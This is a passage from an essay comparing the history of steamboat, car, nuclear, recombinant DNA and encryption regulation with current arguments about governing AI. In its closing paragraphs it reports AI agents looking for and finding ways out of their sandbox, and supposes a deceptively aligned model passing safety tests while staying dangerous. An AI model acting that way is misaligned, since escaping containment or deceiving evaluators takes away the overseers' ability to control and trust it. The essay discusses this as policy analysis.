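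Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, feared that bad publicity about deaths would lead to "almost unbearable restrictions" on cars. He wanted to convince city people that streets were for vehicles. Motor clubs and other car interests, who called themselves "motordom", campaigned to change the law, social customs and traffic engineers' standards.

The most direct threat to cars came in Cincinnati, where a citizens' committee proposed that every car in the city have a governor, a device that would limit its speed to 25 miles per hour. *Traffic Fatalities* (Dawid, 2012) dates the measure to 1923. Supporters had $1,392.66 to spend, all from one manufacturer. Opponents received $7,365.50 from about 2,200 people and companies. In full-page advertisements, they warned that the rule would build a wall around Cincinnati, because no car could enter without a governor. They also pointed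 out that a driver could still exceed the limit by coasting downhill in neutral.

Voters rejected the proposal by 92,427 to 14,012, according to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*. Cars killed 103 people in the city that year and 201 in 1934.

Norton says that the transformation of American streets wasn't the choice of a democratic majority. Cincinnati is a hard case for this claim, because 87% of voters there rejected a serious limit on cars. Money and alarming advertisements surely helped defeat it, but the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council also opposed it, so the campaign wasn't only the car industry's. But the device that voters rejected didn't work downhill, so the result doesn't show that they wanted to give cars the streets.

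Car interests also helped to popularise the word "jaywalker", from "jay", an insult for an unsophisticated country person. Norton told the University of Virginia (2006) that the word strengthened cars' claim to the street by casting doubt on whether pedestrians belonged there. By 1930 Americans routinely applied it to people doing things that had once been respectable. Some cities had restricted pedestrians earlier, and Kansas City enforced a ban on jaywalking from 1912. But Hill (2025), in *Walk Don't Walk Actually Just Don't Walk*, reports that Norton thinks a Los Angeles ordinance of 1925 in effect set the pattern for the country's dependence on cars.

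Keeping people out of the roadway made cars acceptable and may well have saved lives, but it did so by restricting the people in danger, not by making cars safer.

### Fewer deaths per mile, but more deaths

The figures below, except for the last row, come from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026). The last row comes from *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) by NHTSA, the federal road safety agency.

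| Year | Deaths | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,253 | 55 | 24.08 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 737 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 926 | 5.50 |
| 1972 (highest total) | 55,600 | 1,260 | 4.41 |
| 2014 (lowest rate) | 32,744 | 3,026 | 1.08 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 3,294 | 1.19 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 3,324 | 1.10 |

At first, driving grew faster than the risk fell, as in the earlier invented example of learning through use. Between 1921 and 1972, deaths per mile fell by 82%, but the distance Americans drove each year grew to 23 times what it had been, so about four times as many people died. Driving grew more slowly after 1972. By 2024, Americans were driving 2.6 times as far as in 1972, but deaths per mile had fallen by 73%, so annual deaths fell.

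The improvement looks different again when measured by deaths per person, because someone who drives twice as far at half the risk per mile is no safer. By that measure, the worst year was 1937, with 30.8 deaths per 100,000 people, according to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*. The rate in 2023 was 13.4.

### Why driving became safer

Several causes overlapped, and national totals can't separate them. Some years give clues, though.

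Inexperience probably explains part of the terrible early record. The number of registered vehicles quadrupled between 1915 and 1921, so a large share of drivers must have been beginners. As growth slowed, a larger share of drivers had years of practice. Pedestrians also learned to stay out of the way, which reduced deaths per mile independently of drivers' skill.

But experience doesn't guarantee careful driving. In 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans drove 11% fewer miles than the year before, yet the death rate rose from 1.11 to 1.34 per 100 million miles. Cars, roads and hospitals can't have become that much worse in a year, so the most likely explanation is that people drove less carefully. In 1974, when a fuel shortage led the government to impose a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour, deaths fell by about 9,000, or 16%, while miles driven fell by only 2%. The shortage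 may also have changed when and why people drove, but the drop suggests that the people in Cincinnati who wanted to limit speed had good reason to.

Better roads helped by separating opposing traffic and removing dangerous junctions. Traffic also moved onto motorways, which have fewer deaths per mile. That shift can't fully explain the fall in the death rate. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Motor Vehicle Fatalities, Vehicle-Miles, and Associated Rates by Highway Functional System* shows that the rate also fell by more than half on several types of ordinary road between 1980 and the late 1990s.

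Medicine saves people after a crash, so the fall in the death rate overstates how much safer driving itself has become. Medical care is still improving. Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, cites research in which emergency blood transfusions cut deaths among severely injured patients by 37%.

In 1966 Congress passed two laws that let the federal government set safety standards for new vehicles and press states to improve their road safety programmes. Manufacturers soon had to fit seat belts, and steering columns that collapse in a crash instead of impaling the driver. The death rate was already falling before these laws, by an average of 3.2% a year from 1921 to 1966. From 1966 to 2024 it fell by an average of 2.6% a year.

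That comparison is a little unfair to the laws. The easiest improvements probably came first, and the death rate had risen by 12% in the five years before Congress acted. Old cars also stay on the road for years, so standards for new ones couldn't produce a sudden drop like the one after the 1852 steamboat law. The 1966 laws probably saved many lives, but the national trend is poor evidence of how many. The evidence that rules mattered is much stronger for steamboats.

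### What made learning possible

Boilers and cars failed often, and the failures were obvious. Each accident was also local. An exploding boiler could kill 150 people, but it didn't make the boilers on other boats explode. Most people survived to demand changes, and engineers had wreckage to examine.

Even so, people didn't automatically learn the right lesson from frequent accidents. Boilers had been exploding for years when the Franklin Institute disproved the theory that hydrogen was to blame, and confusion about the causes continued long afterwards. Understanding the explosions took experiments as well as experience, and then somebody had to make boat owners act on the results.

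All this took decades. The 1852 law came 22 years after the *Helen McGregor* exploded, and Congress set up federal vehicle standards 43 years after Cincinnati's vote.

Many AI failures, such as ChatGPT's flattery in 2025, are enough like those of steamboats and cars for people to learn from them in the same way. But a flaw in a widely used model is present in every copy, so its effects are less local than those of a weak boiler, and people can't see a flaw that an agent hides. The failures that worry Yudkowsky and Soares would happen only once. The history of steamboats and cars gives no reason to expect people to learn from such failures, but it doesn't prove that the failures will happen either.

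### The cost, and what was hard to undo

Almost 2,000 people died in steamboat boiler explosions on the western rivers from 1837 to 1852, after the Franklin Institute had finished its experiments on boilers. About 1.54 million people died on American roads from 1900 to 1966, before there were federal safety standards for cars.

Nobody could have prevented all of these deaths, and both technologies brought huge benefits. But at 2024's death rate, the driving that Americans did in 1966 would have killed about 11,000 people instead of 50,894. Some of that reduction depended on medicine and engineering that didn't exist yet, but some was already possible, since drivers could have gone more slowly.

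The United States had 15 million registered vehicles in 1923 and 94 million in 1966. Norton describes how Americans rebuilt their cities around the car in the four decades after 1930. A family that had bought a house far from work, shops and public transport could no longer easily vote for slower cars, even if it would have preferred the older kind of city.

Cincinnati's voters already faced a milder version of this problem. A city that limited car speeds on its own risked losing visitors and business to its neighbours. The best time for such a rule may therefore have been before most of the country had cars, even though fewer people had died by then and the case for it looked weaker.

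Steamboats were easier to change than streets and suburbs, which last for generations. The average boat on the western rivers was little more than three years old, so owners were constantly building new ones, and a new safety requirement could reach most of the fleet within a few years.

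## When access was restricted first: nuclear energy, recombinant DNA and encryption

Americans could travel by steamboat or buy a car long before Congress regulated the safety of either. But the American government withheld nuclear energy and strong encryption from most people from the start. In the 1970s biologists briefly paused some of their own research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. All these limits later loosened, but for different reasons.

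### A government monopoly on the atom

In 1946, a year after two American bombs had killed well over 100,000 people in Japan, Congress gave the country's atomic programme to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). *Nuclear Power*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, explains that the government was to own all "special nuclear material", the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a reactor or a bomb. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* also restricted information, allowing knowledge about industrial uses to be shared only once there were "effective and enforceable safeguards" against destructive ones. Until then, private companies were shut out, and so was Britain, although its scientists had helped to build the bomb.

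Congress had excellent evidence that nuclear technology was dangerous but little idea how long other countries would take to copy it. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and Britain tested one in 1952. *Atomic Energy Acts*, an encyclopedia article, says that a Soviet thermonuclear test in August 1953 made extreme secrecy obsolete, because the United States no longer had a monopoly to protect and needed allies. Many Republicans in Congress had wanted private ownership all along.

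That December President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace" at the United Nations. Countries would contribute nuclear material to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. The speech led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, and the United States began helping other countries build research reactors if they promised to use them peacefully. Atoms for Peace was also a campaign for public acceptance, since Eisenhower wanted people to associate the atom with something other than war.

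In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and own reactors with a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, but the government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years.

### Making the peaceful atom acceptable

Companies still hesitated to build reactors, because no insurer would cover the worst accident. In 1957 a study for the AEC estimated that such an accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage to property. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which limited total liability for an accident to $560 million, or 8% of the estimated property damage. Private insurers would pay the first $60 million and the government the rest. Congress meant the Act to last ten years, but has repeatedly renewed it and now makes the industry pay much more of the cost.

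The cap guaranteed victims some money, which a bankrupt power company might not have had, but it left people living near reactors with much of the remaining risk. Companies probably would not have built reactors without the cap, so nuclear power became a normal business partly because Congress exempted it from the usual liability law.

The same year, the AEC started Project Plowshare to find peaceful uses for nuclear explosions. Supporters such as the physicist Edward Teller imagined blasting out harbours, a second canal across Central America, and underground chambers to release natural gas. Lewis Strauss, then the AEC's chairman, hoped the project would also make world opinion more favourable to developing and testing weapons.

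The first big proposal was an artificial harbour in north-west Alaska, near the Inupiat village of Point Hope. The villagers objected. Biologists the AEC had hired to study the area warned that lichen absorbs fallout, caribou eat the lichen, and the villagers ate the caribou. The AEC shelved the plan in 1962. It carried out 27 Plowshare tests, mostly in Nevada. Three of them, in New Mexico and Colorado, released natural gas, but the gas was slightly radioactive and nobody would sell it. In 1974 Colorado's voters gave themselves a veto over further nuclear explosions in the state, and the programme ended three years later. Plowshare had become less acceptable as people learned from experience what the explosions did.

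The AEC both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, the agency tried to protect the public without imposing requirements strict enough to hold back the industry. During the 1960s a growing number of critics thought it was too lenient about radiation, reactor design and plant locations. By 1974 even supporters of nuclear power agreed that one agency shouldn't do both jobs. Congress abolished the AEC and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

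Having a separate regulator didn't prevent the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which melted about half of a reactor's core. After the accident, the regulator paid far more attention to operators' training and to small equipment failures that could lead to larger ones.

The independence of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is in doubt again. The American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC* attributes recent turbulence at the agency to new laws, President Trump's executive orders and a Supreme Court ruling, *Trump v. Slaughter*, that lets a president dismiss the heads of independent agencies. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues) finds that the current reforms have made the NRC more efficient, but warns that badly chosen further changes could undermine its independence and the public's confidence. The industry has needed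 both in order to grow, so people who want to build reactors quickly may have as much reason as anyone to want an independent regulator.

### Fewer weapons than Kennedy feared

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15 to 25 countries had nuclear weapons. Four had them at the time. More than 60 years later, nine countries have them, while about 30 generate nuclear power. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

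The difficulty of making bomb material, not secrecy, kept the number of nuclear-armed countries down. Between 1964 and 1967, a few young physicists with no experience of weapons designed a bomb for an American weapons laboratory using only public information. Experts thought the design would work, but the physicists had no plutonium to build it with. Enriching uranium or extracting plutonium takes a large, expensive plant that is hard to build and fairly hard to hide.

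Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections of their nuclear material. In return, they could have civilian nuclear technology, and the countries with weapons promised to work towards disarmament.

The treaty may deserve only part of the credit. Kennedy meant his numbers as a warning, partly to win support for a nuclear test ban, and they weren't a careful forecast of a world without a treaty. Many countries probably never wanted a bomb, and others relied on America's promise to defend them. But South Korea and Taiwan both began secret work on nuclear weapons in the 1970s and stopped under American pressure, which suggests that nonproliferation efforts had some effect.

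Civilian nuclear power made the policy harder to enforce. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States had supplied its heavy water. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", much as the AEC had described Plowshare. Around the same time, the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan and later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

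Nuclear power spread to many countries, most of which never built weapons, because governments shared reactors much more freely than enrichment plants. Where they shared too much, as with India, they helped to create another nuclear-armed state. Secrecy about weapons failed within a few years, but control of the materials has slowed the spread of weapons for decades without stopping it.

### Biologists pause their own research

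In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked biologists everywhere to suspend the most worrying kinds of experiment, such as adding genes from tumour viruses to bacteria.

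The scientists who called for a pause on some recombinant DNA experiments had no evidence that anyone had been harmed or that the experiments were safe. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. Compliance was easier because few people could do the work yet, and most of them depended on the same public funds and journals.

The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* describes them as leading molecular biologists, along with a few legal experts and journalists. In WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*, Alex Capron, who attended, says the danger was the reason for the meeting, but the participants were mostly excited about the work.

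They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and the riskiest would have to wait. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines with four levels of laboratory containment. Scientists who took NIH money had to follow the guidelines, but private companies did not.

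### Cambridge asks its own residents

Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for fairly high-risk recombinant DNA experiments, and some of its own scientists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held noisy public hearings in the summer of 1976. The city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier work and later extended the halt.

The city then appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, a structural engineer, the owner of a heating-oil business, and Sheldon Krimsky, a philosopher of science. The board questioned scientists on both sides for about four months. In January 1977 it recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH's rules with some additional safeguards. The council made these recommendations law the following month. The law applied to everyone in the city, including companies that the NIH's rules had not covered.

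Many scientists had feared that ordinary people would panic. But Cambridge's citizen review board reached a decision that most biologists could accept, and the city later became one of the world's leading centres of biotechnology. One city can't prove that citizen review generally works, and universities employed many of Cambridge's voters. Still, the board members, who had no research careers to protect, learned enough about an unfamiliar technology to propose sensible changes.

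### Why the rules loosened, and who had framed the risk

Biologists soon replaced some of their guesses with evidence. The strain of *E. coli* that laboratories used survived poorly in the human gut. In the most direct test, researchers working under the strictest containment put DNA from a virus that infects mice into the bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice were much less likely to become infected than if they had received the virus itself. Starting in 1978, the NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages until most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. Bills to regulate the research had already failed in Congress.

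The NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines are a good counterexample to the claim that officials can't correct a precautionary rule. But the NIH could revise them without Congress, and the scientists who knew the most wanted fewer restrictions. A rule is much harder to relax if it is written into a statute or somebody profits from it.

The historian Susan Wright gives a less flattering account in *Molecular Politics* (1994), arguing that scientists narrowed the question until they could answer it reassuringly. At a series of meetings from 1976 onwards, they concentrated on whether the standard laboratory strain could start an epidemic, and paid less attention to other organisms and to the health of laboratory workers. Scientists wanted to avoid legislation, and companies wanted to start making products. Krimsky reached a similar view of the framing in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). Defining the problem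 as the accidental escape of bacteria made molecular biologists the natural people to solve it.

There is some direct evidence of motive. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified crops, quotes the biologist David Baltimore telling an audience in 1974 that the coming meeting was a way of "avoiding governmental responses", which he thought would constrain researchers too much. He also said that scientists were caught between their own interest and the public's.

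The fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar revived the argument. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), published in Science, J. Benjamin Hurlbut of Arizona State University calls the meeting's reputation "near-mythic". He considers its main legacy to be the idea that scientists should earn the public's trust by governing themselves, rather than any particular rule. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, also emphasises that scientists wrote the rules instead of the government, and treats the meeting as the start of an industry that transformed the world economy.

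Over 300 people came to Asilomar in February 2025 for a summit on the future of biotechnology. The organisers responded to some of the criticism of the 1975 meeting by inviting people from outside molecular biology and by discussing biological weapons, which had been left off the agenda in 1975. ISAAA AfriCenter, which promotes agricultural biotechnology, published a grateful account by one of the few African participants, who considers the original meeting very important because scientists there discussed the public's concerns. Kosmehl (2025), in *The new “Spirit of Asilomar”*, was unconvinced and summed up the new spirit as "Move fast, don't ask questions".

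Nobody has traced an epidemic to the research that the 1975 Asilomar meeting allowed. That supports the scientists' judgement about laboratory accidents, but it doesn't answer Wright and Krimsky's complaint about the questions the scientists left out. The participants had decided not to discuss biological weapons, which were the most serious danger. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning these weapons in 1972, but at the time of the meeting it was secretly building an enormous programme to develop them, partly with genetic engineering. Better rules for Californian laboratories couldn't have stopped that programme.

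### Monsanto asks for regulation

The NIH's guidelines covered research, but by the 1980s companies wanted to sell modified crops. In late 1986 four executives of Monsanto, a chemical company moving into biotechnology, visited Vice President George Bush to ask for federal rules. Monsanto had no modified crops to sell yet. Leonard Guarraia, one of the four, told the New York Times in 2001 that they had "bugged him for regulation". They expected government approval to reassure people who were nervous about the technology.

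The US government had recently decided to regulate biotechnology mostly under existing laws, with different agencies responsible for food, plants and pesticides. This normalised modified crops legally before anyone had eaten them. Henry Miller, who once ran the Food and Drug Administration's biotechnology office, accused Monsanto and other large companies of wanting expensive rules that small seed companies couldn't afford.

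Monsanto became less patient under new managers in the 1990s. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration announced that most genetically modified foods wouldn't need its approval before sale, and companies consulted the agency voluntarily. Farmers adopted the crops quickly, and over 90% of American soybeans are now modified. But many Europeans were furious when unlabelled American soybeans began arriving in 1996, and the European Union approved no new modified crops from 1998 to 2004.

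American shoppers mostly didn't notice the change, which is a weak kind of acceptance. European officials had told people that beef was safe, and the public had just learned that "mad cow disease" could infect humans, so stricter American rules might not have reassured Europeans. The products were much the same on both continents, so differences in risk can't explain why Europeans were much more hostile.

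### The encryption disputes

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century, governments had the best methods almost to themselves. That changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people who had never met to communicate securely. Banks and internet companies soon needed encryption, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted to keep it from other countries.

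American officials treated strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. They said terrorists, drug smugglers and foreign armies would use it to hide their messages. The fear was reasonable, but much of the evidence for it was secret, so outsiders couldn't judge how much intelligence the export limits preserved.

The limits applied mainly to key length. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In the mid-1990s a company could easily get permission to export products with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In 1997 a graduate student used a university's workstations to break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

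Americans could legally use stronger encryption at home than companies could export, but many companies didn't want to make two versions of a product. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) note in *Doomed to Repeat History* that some companies exported a weakened version and others stayed out of foreign markets. By the mid-1990s, experts expected the export limits to cost American firms billions of dollars, while foreign customers could easily buy encryption made elsewhere.

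In April 1993 the government tried another approach, which the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced. The Clipper chip would encrypt telephone calls more strongly than many commercial products did. The government would keep the two halves of each chip's key in separate databases, and officials with legal authority for a wiretap could ask for both. Using the chip was voluntary. The National Security Council and the Justice and Commerce Departments were involved in the decision and briefed members of Congress and industry leaders. The encryption method was secret, although the White House offered to let a few outside experts inspect it.

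Companies, computer scientists and civil liberties groups objected at once. In May 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw that let people use the chip's encryption while preventing the government from identifying the right key. Kehl and colleagues call this the "final death blow". They work for an institute that favours strong encryption, but *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, by other scholars, also describes the controls as increasingly ineffective by the early 1990s.

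### A student and his licence

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to export his academic paper, his program and a set of instructions in English. He sued in 1995.

Under the export rules at issue in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a book containing an encryption program was exempt, but the same program on a floppy disk wasn't. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy. They could also refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision. Two of the three judges held that this licensing system gave officials "boundless discretion" over speech and violated the First Amendment.

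Bernstein's lawsuit put pressure on the government but never produced a final ruling against it, though people often credit it with freeing encryption. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the appeals court withdrew its opinion so that more judges could hear the case. The government changed its rules before they heard it, and in 2003 Bernstein lost because the court found that he no longer had standing to sue.

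The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect that January. Companies could sell ordinary retail products with keys of any length to almost anyone abroad, usually after a technical review. Programmers could publish open-source encryption if they emailed the government its internet address. Sales of more specialised products to foreign governments still needed a licence, and seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism remained off limits. If the bureau hadn't responded to a complete review request within 30 days, a company could generally start exporting to customers other than governments. The main harm from a mistaken approval would be that the NSA lost some intelligence.

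### The weak keys that stayed behind

Many web servers kept accepting export-grade keys long after the rules had changed. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker who could intercept a connection could sometimes trick both ends into using one of these keys, break it, and read the traffic. One version of the problem affected about 8% of the million most popular websites. J. Alex Halderman, one of the researchers, blamed the American government for deliberately weakening encryption in the 1990s, according to Boing Boing's *Today's terrifying Web security vulnerability, courtesy of the 1990s crypto wars* (2015).

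Server operators share the blame, since they had 15 years to turn off the old keys. Many did once they knew about the problem, and Threatpost later reported that about 1% of servers still supported one type of export-grade key. But servers wouldn't have had the weak keys without the export limits. The government meant the limits to make foreigners easier to spy on, and years later they had also exposed Americans to anyone able to intercept their connections.

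### What made restriction workable

Governments could limit nuclear weapons for decades but lost control of encryption in a few years. Three differences explain much of this.

| Technology | Does it need scarce materials? | How easily can people copy it? | Is the harm local? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, enriched uranium or plutonium | Designs are easy to copy; the material isn't | No |
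| Nuclear power | Yes, fuel and specialised plants | Slowly and at great expense | Partly; fallout can cross borders |
| Recombinant DNA | No, though few people had the skills in 1974 | Easily for a trained biologist, and bacteria copy themselves | Nobody knew in 1974; laboratory accidents have proved mostly local |
| Encryption | No | Perfectly and almost for free | No; hidden messages and weak keys can matter anywhere |

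Governments can enforce limits on a technology that depends on scarce materials. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and a country that wants more has to build facilities to produce it. The NIH had a weaker form of control over recombinant DNA research because it funded biologists, but this worked only until companies had money of their own. Officials had no comparable way to restrict encryption. Philip Zimmermann released the program PGP in 1991, and it was soon circulating abroad. Officials investigated him for three years, but this did not take the program out of circulation.

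Easy copying also makes a limit hard to restore once it has failed. Canada could stop nuclear supplies to India after India's 1974 test, but nobody can recall a program that a million people already have.

Whether harm is local affects how much a failed limit matters and who ought to decide. Cambridge could reasonably make its own rules for laboratories if the main danger was to people in Cambridge, whereas a city can't do much about the spread of nuclear weapons. The case for a limit is stronger when harm crosses borders, but such a limit requires cooperation from governments that may be unwilling.

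### How the AI camps use these cases

People who favour limits on AI usually cite nuclear technology or the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. An open letter that year called on developers to pause their largest experiments for six months, noting that society had paused other dangerous technologies, such as human cloning. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, had earlier held its own conference at Asilomar to write principles for AI.

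Amodei cited the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles, as a model for a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Sinha objects in The New Indian Express that satellites could count missiles but can't measure self-improvement, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. He adds that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but not underground, where they couldn't.

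Inspectors working inside the data centres might solve some of this problem, and Amodei has proposed something like that for American labs. But a government that accepted foreign inspectors would be letting them near its most valuable commercial and military secrets, which is wider access than the IAEA needs to check a country's uranium.

Narayanan and Kapoor take nearly the opposite lesson from the history of technology. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they adopt a scheme from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who distinguish four ways to govern a new technology: analysing its risks in advance, taking precautions, holding people liable afterwards, and building resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor think the first two suit AI badly because its risks are so hard to identify before people use it. They also object to a nonproliferation "mindset" that moves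 control to the most central authority possible. Clipper fits that description because its safety depended on the government's databases and on a secret method that most experts couldn't check.

Asilomar complicates both sides' arguments. The pause shows that people can stop dangerous research before anyone gets hurt, and relax the rules when evidence comes in. But it lasted months and involved a small number of academics who had no products to sell. AI companies that paused would give up billions of dollars in revenue, and some of their competitors would try to take it.

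Advocates of open-weight models prefer the comparison with encryption, which officials tried and failed to restrict. That comparison suits published models, whose weights are as easy to copy as any other file. Training a leading model is more like the case of uranium, because it requires an enormous number of advanced chips that only a few companies can make. Limits on training could therefore work for a while, although chips have far more harmless uses than enriched uranium and the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling.

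The legal comparison is weak too. The judges in Bernstein's case protected source code because programmers use it to express ideas and write it for other people to read. Hardly anyone can read a model's billions of weights, so a court might well decide that publishing them isn't speech. The opinion in Bernstein's case was also withdrawn, so it wouldn't bind that court.

The risks also differ. Strong encryption made criminals harder to catch, but it protected everyone else and never acted on its own. A laboratory could contain *E. coli* with sealed rooms and a weakened strain because bacteria don't plan escapes, whereas OpenAI's agents looked for ways out of their sandbox in July 2026 and found some. An experiment on mice could show that a strain was fairly harmless, but a deceptively aligned AI model could pass a safety test and still be dangerous. The biologists' method of starting with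 strict containment and relaxing it as evidence arrives would still make sense for AI, but the evidence would have to be much harder to fake.
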